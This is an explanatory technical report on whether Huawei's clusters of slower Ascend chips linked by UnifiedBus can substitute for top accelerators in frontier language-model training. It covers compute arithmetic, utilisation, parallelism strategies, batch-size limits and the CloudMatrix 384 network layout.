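# Whether clusters of slower AI chips with fast interconnects can replace top accelerators in frontier training

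## What do the chip, the interconnect and the cluster each contribute to a training run?

Companies train large language models on clusters of accelerators, which are chips built for the matrix arithmetic that makes up nearly all of the work. Nvidia calls its accelerators GPUs, Google calls its own TPUs, and the Chinese company Huawei calls its own NPUs. Training a large model takes many accelerators. *UB-Mesh* (Liao, Liu et al., 2025), a paper on Huawei's design for a data-centre network, notes that Meta's Llama 3 used 16,000 GPUs for 54 days. Leading companies have since put 100,000 GPUs into one training system. A cluster's performance depends on the speed of each chip, the links between chips, and how many chips the owner can get. US export restrictions keep the fastest chips, and the equipment for making them, from Chinese companies. Huawei therefore joins hundreds or thousands of its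 own slower chips with a fast interconnect, UnifiedBus, and sells the result as one machine. The industry calls such a machine a supernode, and Huawei's brand name for it is SuperPoD.

Huawei's leaders have publicly made the case for this several times. Ren Zhengfei, the founder, told the *People's Daily* in June 2025 that Huawei's single chips were still a generation behind American ones. He said the company uses "cluster computing to compensate for single chips", as translated by Schneider (2025) in *Huawei Founder on US v China and Basic Research*. That September, Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in his keynote *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025) that Huawei chose to concentrate on combining chips because it has no access to advanced process nodes, the manufacturing generations that fit the most transistors into a given area. A year later, in a press roundtable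 reproduced in Chinese by 母 (2026) in *华为开创AI时代计算架构*, Xu said that domestic manufacturing still held back the single chip, but that Huawei led the world in connecting many chips into one computer.

Ren made both a weak and a strong version of this claim in the same interview. The weak version is that clusters of slower chips are good enough for practical use. Hardly anyone would dispute that, since such a cluster can obviously train some model. The strong version is that "with stacking and clustering, our computing outcomes match the state of the art". Lim (2025) explains in *China can shrug off U.S. tech controls* that stacking means bundling several chips into one package, so Ren's sentence also covers an improvement to the chip itself. The strong version is the one that matters for frontier training, and testing it means knowing what a training run requires of the hardware.

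### The training step

Training repeats one step many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the model reads a batch of text, split into word fragments called tokens, and predicts each next token. A number called the loss measures how wrong the predictions were. The backward pass then computes the gradient, which is how much a small change in each of the model's weights would change the loss. If several groups of chips have each processed a different part of the batch, they exchange their gradients and sum them. An optimiser then adjusts every weight slightly. In the usual synchronous form of training, no chip can start the next step until the exchange is complete, so the slowest chip or link limits the speed of the whole run.

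The amount of arithmetic follows from a short count. One FLOP is one operation on decimal numbers. In the forward pass each weight multiplies one number and the chip adds the product to a running sum, which makes 2 FLOP per weight per token. The backward pass costs twice as much, because each layer needs two matrix products instead of one: one for the gradient of its own weights and one for the signal that it hands to the layer before. That gives 6 FLOP per weight per token, or, for a model with N parameters (another word for weights) and D tokens of training text,

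C ≈ 6 × N × D.

How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* explains this calculation in detail. The rule leaves out the comparisons between tokens in the attention layers, which grow with the length of the text, so it underestimates the compute for very long inputs. Many current models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, so N for these models counts only the active parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*). Training a model with 37 billion active parameters on, say, 15 trillion tokens would take about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

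The formula doesn't depend on the hardware, so a run needs the same 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations on fast chips or slow ones. This is why the substitution is worth considering.

### Peak compute, number formats and memory

A chip's peak compute is its maker's rating in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), before any losses. The rating depends on the number format. BF16 stores each number in 16 bits, FP8 in 8 and FP4 in 4. Halving the width usually lets a chip do about twice as many operations per second, but with less precision. Huawei's Ascend 950 series, for example, is rated at 1 PFLOP/s (10¹⁵ FLOP/s) in FP8 and 2 PFLOP/s in FP4. A laboratory can count the higher figure only if its training stays stable at the lower precision.

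Chip ratings often omit the number format, so they need checking. Xu rated the supernode of 384 Ascend 910C packages, which Huawei's cloud business offers as CloudMatrix 384, at 300 PFLOP/s, or about 0.78 PFLOP/s per package, without naming a format. Zuo and colleagues describe the chip as supporting 16-bit formats and the 8-bit integer format INT8, and their efficiency figures imply roughly 1.5 PFLOP/s per package in INT8. Half of that is close to 0.78, so Xu's number is almost certainly a 16-bit one. The difference between it and the Ascend 950's FP8 rating therefore can't be read as one generation's progress, because the formats differ. Each 910C package also holds two dies (separate pieces of silicon), so a figure per die is half the figure per package.

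How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* lists three limits on a chip: the speed of its arithmetic, the bandwidth for moving data and the total memory. Accelerators keep their data in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. The Ascend 950DT, the version of the 950 for training, has 144 GB of HBM and can read 4 TB per second. Dividing the chip's FP8 rating by that bandwidth shows that it must do about 250 operations for every byte it fetches to keep its arithmetic units busy. Training mostly reaches this ratio because a chip can use each weight it fetches on thousands of tokens at once, but generating text one token at a time often does not.

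Memory capacity is the harder constraint for large models. A common training recipe keeps about 16 bytes per parameter, for the weight, its gradient and the optimiser's records. A model with a trillion parameters, including those of experts that are idle for a given token, then needs 16 TB. That would fill 111 chips of the 950DT's size before they stored any intermediate results. Recomputation saves some memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again in the backward pass. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to training on many GPUs, discusses this among the trades between memory, computation and communication. But no frontier model fits on one chip, fast or slow, so training also depends on the links between chips.

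### Utilisation and the two networks

The standard measure of what survives from the rating is model FLOP utilisation (MFU):

MFU = 6 × N × (tokens per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip).

The numerator of MFU includes only the arithmetic that the model itself requires, so neither recomputation, which keeps the chips busy, nor time spent waiting for data raises MFU. Xu's 300 PFLOP/s supernode would finish the run of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 128 days at its full rating, but would need 321 days at an MFU of 40 per cent.

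Much of the loss comes from communication, which runs over two different networks in a cluster. The scale-up domain is the group of chips joined by the fastest links, and its members can read each other's memory directly. The slower scale-out network connects these domains into a cluster. Xu said that bandwidth in Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, drops from 1.8 TB/s inside the rack to 0.2 TB/s outside it. These figures come from a competitor of Nvidia, but a ninefold drop shows why engineers care so much about which traffic crosses the boundary. For UnifiedBus, Xu gave a figure of up to 0.8 TB/s between cabinets. CloudMatrix 384 also has two networks. Zuo and colleagues report that bandwidth between servers inside the supernode is within 3 per cent of that inside a single server, while traffic between supernodes travels over a separate network.

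### Four ways to divide the work

The way the laboratory divides the model determines which traffic crosses the boundary. Liao and colleagues counted the data that each method of division moved while training an in-house mixture-of-experts model with 2 trillion parameters. They do not state what period the counts cover, though it appears to be a single training step. Most of the exchanges are collective operations, in which every chip in a group takes part.

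| Method | Exchange | Size of one transfer | Transfers | Share of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | sum partial results | 360 MB | 4,992 | 52.9% |
| Sequence parallelism | collect pieces of a text | 180 MB and 360 MB | 4,992 and 1,664 | 44.1% |
| Expert parallelism | all chips to all chips | 10.5 MB | 4,992 | 1.5% |
| Data parallelism | sum gradients | 712 MB | 64 | 1.3% |
| Pipeline parallelism | one chip to the next | 192 MB | 26 | 0.1% |

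Data parallelism gives each group of chips its own copy of the model and a different share of the batch. The groups need to exchange only gradients, which they sum once per step. This is a lot of data, since every weight has a gradient, but the chips can send the gradients for the last layers while still calculating those for earlier layers. A slow network can therefore handle this traffic reasonably well.

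Tensor parallelism splits each layer's weight matrices across several chips. Each chip then holds only a partial result for the layer, and the group must add these together before the next layer can begin. This exchange happens in every layer, in both the forward and backward passes, and the chips have little other work to do while it runs. Liao and colleagues report that such a group usually has 8 to 64 neighbouring chips. Sequence parallelism, which splits a long text across chips instead of a matrix, is closely related and creates similarly heavy traffic.

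Pipeline parallelism divides the model's layers into stages, with one chip or group of chips holding the first few layers, another the next few, and so on. Only activations (the intermediate results) pass forward between stages, and only the matching gradients pass back, so this method moves the least data of all. However, chips sit idle for part of each step, because the last stage must wait for the first activations to arrive and the first stage must wait at the end for gradients to return. Engineers reduce this idle time by splitting the batch into many small pieces and feeding them in one after another.

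Expert parallelism puts the different experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips. In every layer that has experts, each token has to travel to the chips that hold its experts, and the results have to travel back. In Liao and colleagues' count, these transfers are small but as numerous as those in tensor parallelism, so the delay of each one matters more than the table's 1.5 per cent suggests. The destinations also depend on the text, so some chips can be overloaded while others wait. Zuo and colleagues class both expert and tensor parallelism as hard to extend beyond one server over an ordinary network, whereas such networks usually serve data and pipeline parallelism.

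The percentages come from one model, and from a company that sells the network they favor. A laboratory that trained without tensor parallelism would get a very different table, and Liao and colleagues allow for some variation between architectures. The frequencies are a safer guide because they follow from the methods, in which some exchanges recur in every layer and others happen only once per step. A larger scale-up domain lets more chips share the work of a single layer, or hold more of the experts, without sending the frequent exchanges over the slow network, but it does not add computing power.

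### Effective compute and the three parts of the question

The quantity that decides between fast chips and slow ones is effective compute, the FLOP that a laboratory can really put into a training run after all hardware losses:

effective compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s × MFU × share of time running × length of the run.

MFU here is measured only while the run is making progress. An average over the whole calendar period already includes the stoppages, so adjusting for them separately would count them twice. Forecasters of AI progress also use "effective compute" to mean FLOP multiplied by gains from better algorithms, so that a method needing half the operations for the same result doubles the total. That definition is useful for predicting what models will be able to do, but less useful for judging hardware, because a better algorithm generally helps the owner of fast chips too.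 Below, the term has only the hardware meaning.

Huawei's claim can be split into three questions, starting with whether slower chips can match faster ones in total FLOP/s. On paper, a cluster's total is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each. In 2025 Xu announced a cluster of more than 520,000 Ascend 950DT chips, rated at 524 EFLOP/s (5.24 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s) in FP8. He claimed 2.5 times as many processors as Colossus, the cluster of the American company xAI, and 1.3 times the computing power. By Huawei's own comparison, each of its chips is about half as fast as one of xAI's, and Huawei makes up the difference by using more of them.

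It is less certain that clusters of slower chips can match clusters of top accelerators in usable FLOP/s, because losses tend to grow with the number of chips. Yang Chaobin, a Huawei executive, said in September 2026 that models may use as little as 20 per cent of the capacity of a 100,000-NPU cluster with a traditional design, according to a press release published in *Huawei unveils new UnifiedBus computing architecture for SuperPoDs and clusters* (Baldock, 2026). *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲* (杨, 2026) reports that Wang Tao, a rotating chairman of Huawei, said at the same event that communication takes over 40 per cent of training time in such clusters. He also cited a Huawei simulation in which supernodes of about 4,000 chips raised MFU by a factor of 2.75 over eight-chip servers. Faster communication alone would not explain that gain if communication takes 40 per cent of the time, because removing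 it entirely would speed up training by a factor of 1.67 at most. A factor of 2.75 would require it to take at least 64 per cent. Either the share in the simulated cluster was far above 40 per cent, or the simulated gain also included reductions in other losses.

The final factor is the number of chips a country can obtain, which a faster interconnect does not increase. A design that needs twice as many chips needs factories that can make them. The large Ascend 950 cluster that Huawei was deploying and testing in September 2026 had 256,000 cards, about half the size of the one Xu had announced a year before. At the 2026 roundtable, Xu was asked how Huawei would get Chinese developers to train on its chips. The English summary, Media OutReach Newswire's *Huawei Pioneers a New Computing Architecture for the AI Era* (2026), gives his answer as "We can only supply based on how much that's produced."

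## When can many slower chips do the work of fewer fast ones?

If supply is no obstacle and a laboratory replaces each fast chip with k chips that are k times slower, the cluster's total rated speed and the arithmetic in the run stay the same. But each chip now works on a smaller piece and has to exchange data with others. The amount of data depends on how the laboratory uses the extra chips, which can hold more copies of the model, divide each layer more finely, lengthen the pipeline or spread out the experts.

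The GPU in Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 rack can serve as the fast chip and the Ascend 910C package as the slow one. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) gives the Nvidia rack's peak in 16-bit formats as 360 PFLOP/s. That rating assumes that the chip can skip half the numbers in a matrix because they are zero. Ordinary training does not allow this, so the relevant peak is 180 PFLOP/s for the rack, or 2.5 PFLOP/s for each of its 72 GPUs. Each GPU has 900 GB/s of link bandwidth in each direction. The Ascend 910C has a peak of 0.78 PFLOP/s and about 390 GB/s in each direction over UnifiedBus, so k is about 3.2. The slow chip has 31 per cent of the fast chip's arithmetic speed but 43 per cent of its link bandwidth, so it has more bandwidth relative to its speed.

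### Data parallelism

Copies of the model sum their gradients through an all-reduce, an operation in which every chip contributes a number and ends up with the total. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) shows that summing each number across n chips takes at least 2(n−1) messages, because the partial sums must be combined and the total then sent back out. Each chip therefore receives an average of at least 2(n−1)/n numbers per parameter, a minimum that approaches two as n grows.

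A slow chip with its own copy of the model receives as much gradient data per step as a fast chip did. It also has the same time to receive it, because its share of the batch is k times smaller and it works k times more slowly. So each slow chip needs a link as fast as the fast chip's, and because there are k times as many chips, the network needs k times the total bandwidth.

The size of the batch decides whether this traffic causes any delay. With 16-bit gradients, a chip receives about 4N bytes per step for a model of N parameters, which takes 4N/W seconds over a link of W bytes per second. The backward pass, during which the exchange can run, takes 4N × (tokens per chip) ÷ F seconds on a chip of F FLOP/s. The arithmetic hides the exchange if

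tokens per chip > F ÷ W.

*How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, from How To Scale Your Model, gives the same condition. For Google's TPU v5p, the minimum is 2,550 tokens per chip when the chips communicate along one axis of their grid, and 850 when they use all three. In the example, the fast chip needs about 2,780 tokens and the slow one 2,000, but the laboratory needs 3.2 times as many slow chips. A cluster of 10,000 fast chips therefore needs a batch of 28 million tokens, while the equivalent 32,000 slow chips need 64 million. Real clusters need larger batches because much of the gradient traffic crosses the slower scale-out network.

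In fully sharded data parallelism, each chip stores only a slice of the model, and the chips collect each layer's weights from one another just before using them. This saves a great deal of memory but, according to How To Scale Your Model, does not change the balance between communication and arithmetic.

### Tensor parallelism

Let h be the hidden width, the number of values that represent one token as it passes from layer to layer. A standard layer of a transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, has about 12h² weights. At 2 FLOP per weight, the forward pass costs 24h² FLOP per token. A group of t chips, each running at F FLOP/s, finishes this in

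compute time = 24h² ÷ (tF).

Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, describe the usual way to cut such a layer, which needs two all-reduces in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Each all-reduce sums h values per token, or 2h bytes in BF16, and each chip receives about twice that amount. The two in the forward pass therefore bring 8h bytes to every chip:

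communication time = 8h ÷ W.

Dividing the second time by the first gives

communication ÷ compute = tF ÷ (3hW).

The product tF is the rated speed of the whole group, which stays the same when kt slow chips replace t fast ones. Only W changes, so each slow chip again needs the fast chip's full link bandwidth. The number of tokens has dropped out of the formula, which means that a larger batch does not help here as it does with data parallelism. A wider model does. For h = 8,192 the ratios are:

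| Group | Peak per chip | Link per chip, one way | Communication ÷ compute, forward pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 fast chips | 2.5 PFLOP/s | 900 GB/s | 0.90 |
| 25 slow chips | 0.78 PFLOP/s | 390 GB/s | 2.03 |
| 8 slow chips | 0.78 PFLOP/s | 390 GB/s | 0.65 |

The backward pass does twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass but the same amount of communication, so over a whole step the ratio of communication time to arithmetic time falls by a third, to 0.60 for the eight fast chips and 1.36 for the 25 slow ones. If communication and arithmetic never overlap, the slow group takes about 1.5 times as long as the fast group over the same layer. Perfect overlap would only reduce this to about 1.4, because the links would still limit the slow group's speed.

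These numbers rest on several assumptions. The factor of two for an all-reduce is more exactly 1.75 for eight chips and 1.92 for 25, which lowers the forward ratios to 0.79 and 1.95. Switches that sum the data in transit can cut the traffic by about half. The formula leaves out latency and the comparisons between tokens in attention, and it assumes that chips calculate at their rated speed, which they don't. Raffi and colleagues built a benchmark that replaces the arithmetic with pauses calculated from the ratings, and on one eight-GPU server an ordinary training program took about 2.5 times as long as the benchmark. Slower arithmetic lowers the ratio for both kinds of chip. Communication can also partly overlap with calculation. Huawei reports in *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) that, for a model with 718 billion parameters, splitting the work into four pieces and communicating while calculation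 continued reduced the exposed communication time roughly fourfold.

Eight slow chips have a lower ratio than eight fast ones, so a lab can keep its tensor-parallel groups at eight chips and lose nothing within each layer. But it then has 3.2 times as many groups, which it must use as extra copies of the model or extra pipeline stages.

### Pipeline parallelism

Suppose that a pipeline has p stages and that the batch enters it in m small pieces, called microbatches. Every stage needs one time slot per microbatch. The last stage waits p−1 slots for its first microbatch and then works for m slots. The backward pass runs the same way in reverse, so the idle share of the time is

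idle share = (p−1) ÷ (m+p−1).

*Pangu Ultra MoE* used 16 pipeline stages and reports that an ordinary schedule leaves chips idle 18.98 per cent of the time. The formula gives the same figure for 64 microbatches. With three times as many stages and the same 64 microbatches, the chips would be idle 42 per cent of the time. Using the extra chips to run more copies of the model hardly helps, because each copy would get a third as many microbatches and its 16-stage pipeline would be idle about 41 per cent of the time. The amount of data each stage passes on hardly changes in either case, so faster links would not remove the waiting.

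Better schedules reduce the idle share. Narayanan and colleagues gave each chip several separate groups of layers instead of one, so each microbatch passes through the pipeline several times in shorter slots. With v groups per chip, the idle share falls to (p−1) ÷ (vm+p−1), but traffic between stages grows by a factor of v. Huawei used two groups per chip and reports an idle share of 10.49 per cent, which again matches the formula. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe a newer schedule that fills the gaps completely by postponing part of the backward pass, but it needs at least 2p−1 microbatches and about twice the memory.

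With a large scale-up domain, engineers can instead remove the pipeline. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), from China Telecom's AI laboratory, reports a test of this on 1,024 Ascend chips with a 285-billion-parameter model. With four pipeline stages and eight microbatches, the idle share is 27 per cent, and a step took 36.4 seconds. The engineers then removed the stages, sharded the weights inside each SuperPoD, and sent only summed gradients between SuperPoDs. The step time fell to 31.8 seconds. Removing the idle time without adding other delays would have cut it to about 26.5 seconds, so the new layout achieved a little under half of the possible gain. Collecting the sharded weights presumably accounts for much of the difference.

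### Expert parallelism

In expert parallelism, tokens travel to their experts and back in two all-to-alls, collective operations in which each chip sends different data to every other chip in the group. The total traffic depends on the number of tokens, the hidden width and the number of experts per token, and barely on the number of chips. If k slow chips replace each fast one, each slow chip sends and receives about 1/k as much data as a fast chip would. Of the four methods, this is the only one in which link bandwidth can fall in proportion to chip speed.

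The difficulty is that each slow chip sends 1/k as much data to k times as many partners. The average message is therefore 1/k² the size, or about a tenth in the example, so the fixed delay of each message matters more. The expert group also has to fit inside the scale-up domain. If 64 chips in eight servers share the experts evenly, seven of every eight transfers leave the server. An NVL72 rack can hold an expert group of 64 fast chips, but the equivalent 205 slow chips would need a larger domain, such as a CloudMatrix 384. This is the best technical argument for Huawei's large domains, and Zuo and colleagues list larger tensor- and expert-parallel groups first among the benefits of UnifiedBus.

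Before Huawei had such domains, it had to limit traffic over the slower links between servers. The model in *Pangu Ultra MoE* sends each token to eight experts, so an ordinary all-to-all would have moved up to eight copies of a token between servers. Huawei's engineers instead had servers share all their tokens in bulk, which moved three copies of each token, and then sent the tokens to their experts over the faster links inside each server.

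Small experts also use chips more efficiently when they are kept whole. Tensor parallelism across eight chips would have split each of Pangu's experts, which are 2,048 values wide, into strips 256 wide. According to the Pangu report, matrices that small make poor use of the chip, so the team distributed complete experts across chips instead.

### Cutting in several directions at once

Data parallelism and ordinary tensor parallelism are the least favourable cases. They split the work along only one dimension, so each slow chip needs a full-speed link. A matrix multiplication is like a block whose three sides are the number of tokens and the two widths of the weight matrix. The block's volume represents the arithmetic, and its faces represent the data to be exchanged. Cutting the block into k slices along one side leaves one face of every slice at full size. Cutting it into k pieces along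 two sides shrinks the largest face by a factor of √k, and cutting evenly along all three shrinks every face by a factor of k^⅔.

The required link speed falls accordingly. In the example, k is 3.2 and the fast chip has 900 GB/s, so each slow chip would need about 500 GB/s with cuts in two directions or about 415 GB/s with cuts in three. The slow chips actually have 390 GB/s, slightly less than the 415 GB/s needed. These estimates follow from the formulas of Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, who find that cube-shaped pieces minimise traffic but that real clusters rarely achieve them exactly. Cutting each weight matrix in both directions also doubles the number of network delays. In a simplified version of their model, the most efficient way to use more chips is to increase the size of the tensor-parallel group with the square root of the cluster size, and the numbers of copies and stages with its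 fourth root. A laboratory with 3.2 times as many chips would then enlarge its tensor-parallel groups from 8 to about 14 chips and use about a third more copies and stages.

Narayanan and colleagues found that bad combinations of tensor and pipeline parallelism could halve training speed, even on a cluster with high-bandwidth links between servers.

### Matrices too small to fill a chip

If the pieces of a matrix are too small, a chip takes longer to read them from memory than to multiply them. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that Nvidia's H100, which has 2 PFLOP/s in 8-bit formats and 3.35 TB/s of memory bandwidth, breaks even at square matrices about 900 values wide. The same calculation gives about 375 for the Ascend 950DT, because it has half the arithmetic speed and slightly more memory bandwidth. If two of these chips replaced one H100 and split a 900-wide problem, each would do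 as much arithmetic as in a 710-wide problem, still well above their break-even point. A slower chip can therefore handle smaller pieces efficiently, provided that its maker has not reduced the memory bandwidth along with the arithmetic speed.

Laboratories can also build the model with fewer, wider layers. For the same number of parameters, this makes the matrices larger and reduces the number of exchanges between chips that must happen one after another. China Telecom compared a 60-layer version of its model with a 45-layer version that had wider experts, and the 45-layer version trained about 10 per cent faster on Ascend chips.

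### The critical batch size

Data and pipeline parallelism both work better with a large batch, but the batch cannot grow forever. A larger batch gives a less noisy estimate of the gradient, and once the estimate is good enough, more data per step adds little. Sam McCandlish and colleagues proposed a formula for this in 2018, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use:

improvement per step = largest possible improvement ÷ (1 + b_noise ÷ b),

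where b is the batch size and b_noise measures how noisy the gradient is. The critical batch size is the point where b equals b_noise. A step there achieves half the largest possible improvement. Doubling the batch again raises this to two-thirds, so the laboratory pays for twice the arithmetic and gets only a third more progress.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses an empirical law from Zhang and colleagues, in which the critical batch for a run on D tokens is 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* quotes the same law with a factor of 17.75. For the 15 trillion tokens of the earlier example, the two versions give critical batches of 36 and 28 million tokens, though researchers have only tested such laws on far smaller runs. The 10,000 fast chips need a batch of 28 million tokens, which is just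 about within these limits, but the 32,000 slow chips need 64 million, which exceeds both. Data parallelism alone would then waste arithmetic on the slow cluster, so the laboratory would have to combine it with other methods. *How To Scale Your Model* calculates that adding tensor parallelism on the TPU v5p lowers the minimum batch from 850 tokens per chip to about 100.

*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) measured the critical batch size directly during training and found that it starts near zero, rises quickly and then levels off, in much the same way for models of 1 and 7 billion parameters. By starting with a small batch and enlarging it, the researchers trained the smaller model to a slightly better loss in 43 per cent fewer steps. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) finds that the relation between batch size and the number of steps needed depends on the amount of training text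 and hardly at all on the size of the model. A laboratory can therefore use a larger batch if it trains on more text, but not simply because its model is larger. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) distinguishes the critical batch size, which concerns the trade-off between steps and data, from the optimal batch size, which gives the best final model.

### Latency

Each layer has to wait for the previous layer, and each training step for the previous step, so extra chips cannot shorten this sequence. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured a minimum of about 4.5 microseconds for any matrix multiplication on Nvidia's A100, however small, and allowed 9 microseconds including network delay. With two multiplications per layer in both the forward and backward passes, a model with L layers needs at least 4 × L × 9 microseconds per step.

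For a model with 60 layers, this comes to about 2 milliseconds. A run on 15 trillion tokens with a batch of 36 million has about 420,000 steps, and finishing it in three months allows about 19 seconds per step. Latency is therefore far from an absolute limit for such a run, and matters mainly for the small messages between experts. Adding chips can increase latency, because the delay of one common all-reduce method grows with the logarithm of the number of servers, according to Epoch AI. Zuo and colleagues put the extra delay between servers in CloudMatrix 384 at under 1 microsecond.

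### How large a run these limits allow

Erdil, of the research group Epoch AI, and Schneider-Joseph combined these constraints in a simulator in 2024. It searched for the best layout for a three-month run on Nvidia hardware of that time, and they defined the end of efficient scaling as the point where MFU falls below 80 per cent of what a single GPU can sustain. For models without experts, they found:

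| Hardware | Efficient scaling ends at |
|---|---|
| A100 servers | 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| H100 servers | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| H100s, all joined at NVLink speed | 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| H100s, all joined at NVLink speed, with a tenth of the latency | 5 × 10³¹ FLOP |

At existing latencies, a training run of about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP could not finish in three months on any number of chips.

Two of these results apply directly to slower chips. The A100 is much slower than the H100 but scales slightly further, because Nvidia raised the H100's arithmetic speed by more than its bandwidth. Connecting all the H100s at scale-up speed, an extreme version of what Huawei is attempting, raises the limit twentyfold. According to their formula for the bandwidth limit, however, if a chip is k times slower in arithmetic, memory and network alike, the limit falls by a factor of k², or about tenfold in the example. It does not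 fall if network bandwidth per chip drops by a factor of no more than √k.

Even the lower figure, the H100 limit, is about 6,000 times larger than the run of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The cluster of 520,000 Ascend 950DT chips that Xu announced would produce about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months at an MFU of 40 per cent, which is less than a tenth of that limit. So data movement does not rule out frontier training on slower chips, although it can make the training less efficient.

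The estimates are rough. The main formula depends on the square of the batch size divided by the number of layers, and it uses a batch of only 4 million tokens. How To Scale Your Model reports about 40 million for DeepSeek-V2, which would raise the result a hundredfold. Epoch AI calculates that the batch-size law of Zhang and colleagues raises the limit of efficient scaling from 2 × 10²⁸ to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The estimates could also be too high, because the simulator assumes that chips never fail and that tokens spread evenly over the experts.

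Later work has tested models of this kind against real runs, though on much smaller ones. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) predicts MFU from the parallel layout and checks the predictions for mixture-of-experts models with up to 434 billion parameters on 32 to 512 GPUs. None of these tests used tensor parallelism, the method that puts the most strain on the links. In a larger test, Huawei's simulator predicted that one forward and backward pass of Pangu Ultra MoE on about 6,000 Ascend chips would take 15.49 seconds, and the measured time was 17.20 seconds. The *Pangu Ultra MoE* paper attributes the gap to idealised assumptions, such as perfect overlap and evenly distributed work. An error of 10 per cent is small enough for choosing a layout, but nobody has published a comparable check at hundreds of thousands of chips.

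### Work that needs little coupling

All of this concerns pretraining, in which every chip works on the same step. Most leading models now also go through reinforcement learning after pretraining, and a large part of it is much less demanding. The model makes many attempts at a task, such as a maths or programming problem, a grader scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts requires only forward passes. Each group of chips that can hold a copy of the model works on its own attempts, sends back the results, and occasionally receives new weights. The groups don't exchange gradients, so k times as many slow groups can produce about as many attempts as the fast ones.

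Generation also suits slower chips because it often depends more on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic, and k slow chips have k sets of memory. The main drawback is that a single attempt can take a long time, since the model produces its tokens one after another. When Zuo and colleagues served the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on CloudMatrix 384, each NPU produced 1,943 tokens per second, with a delay of just under 50 milliseconds between the tokens of one answer. Cutting the delay to under 15 milliseconds reduced each NPU's output by almost three-quarters, to 538 tokens per second. An attempt of 50,000 tokens would take about 42 minutes at the longer delay and about 12 minutes at the shorter one.

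A laboratory can avoid much of the waiting by running generation and optimisation separately. In *TeleChat to Xing4*, the two run on different pools of chips, and the system starts somewhat more attempts than it needs so that a few slow ones do not hold up the rest. Attempts still unfinished when the weights change continue under the new weights. A long attempt can therefore contain text from several versions of the model, so the system records which version produced each part to let the optimiser allow for it. The optimiser still has to sum gradients across its chips, which places the same demands on the links as in pretraining.

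## How does Huawei's UnifiedBus join hundreds or thousands of chips?

A large group of slow chips can share a layer or a set of experts only if fast links join all of them, and one server holds just eight. Huawei joins larger groups with UnifiedBus (UB), a single protocol for the links between accelerators, ordinary processors and switches. According to Xu, research on it began in 2019. Version 1.0 runs in CloudMatrix 384, which Huawei has delivered since March 2025. Version 2.0 is for the Atlas 950, which went on sale in September 2026. By then Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 CloudMatrix 384 supernodes, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). The most detailed measurements of UnifiedBus come from CloudMatrix 384.

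### The layout of CloudMatrix 384

Each server holds eight Ascend 910C packages, four Huawei Kunpeng CPUs and seven UnifiedBus switch chips. Twelve racks hold the 48 servers, and four more racks hold a second level of switches. Zuo and colleagues describe the network as seven separate planes. Every server has one switch chip in each plane, with 16 uplinks, one to each of that plane's 16 second-level chips. Each second-level chip has 48 ports, one for each server.

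That adds up to 336 first-level and 112 second-level switch chips, or 448 for 384 accelerators. With this many switches, the links leaving a server can carry as much data as its chips can send. The machine is limited to 48 servers because they use every port on the second-level chips. Zuo and colleagues calculate that the switching cost per accelerator is the same for supernodes of 192, 288 and 384 packages, because each of these sizes fills every port. A larger machine needs switches with more ports, a third level of switches, or a different layout.

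### A read from a distant chip

When a core on one chip needs a few kilobytes from the memory of a chip in another server, the program uses an ordinary virtual address, as it would for local memory. The chip looks up the address in its page table, which maps virtual addresses to physical ones. CloudMatrix gives all the HBM in the supernode, about 49 TB, a single range of physical addresses, so the table entry can point to memory on the distant chip.

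The request therefore leaves the chip over a UB link and reaches one of the seven switches in the server. This switch passes it up to a second-level switch in the same plane, which sends it down to the destination server. There, another first-level switch delivers it to the right die. The die reads its HBM without involving the distant chip's cores, and the data travel back through the switches to a small buffer beside the requesting core. A read within one server uses only the first level of switches, and a read from the other die in the same package doesn't go through any switches.

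*Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025), by Huawei's xDeepServe team, describes two kinds of hardware that make such transfers. Memory transfer engines in the cores start quickly but can move only as much as a core's buffer holds, at most a few hundred kilobytes. Separate DMA engines can copy several gigabytes at once but take longer to start.

The single address space is less complete for the CPUs. In the standard configuration, a CPU cannot use an ordinary read to reach memory attached to a CPU in another server. In *StrataCL*, a paper on a communication library for CloudMatrix 384, Hu, Qin and colleagues (2026) changed firmware settings and switch tables to allow such reads. The change cut the time for broadcasting control information from 60 microseconds to 7 or 8.

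### Latency and bandwidth

Hu and colleagues, several of whom work at Huawei, also measured how access to memory depends on distance:

| Location of the memory | Latency | Bandwidth, one way |
|---|---|---|
| Other die in the same package | 0.2 µs | 210 GB/s |
| Another package in the same server | 0.7 µs | 170 GB/s |
| Another server | 2.1 µs | 150 GB/s |

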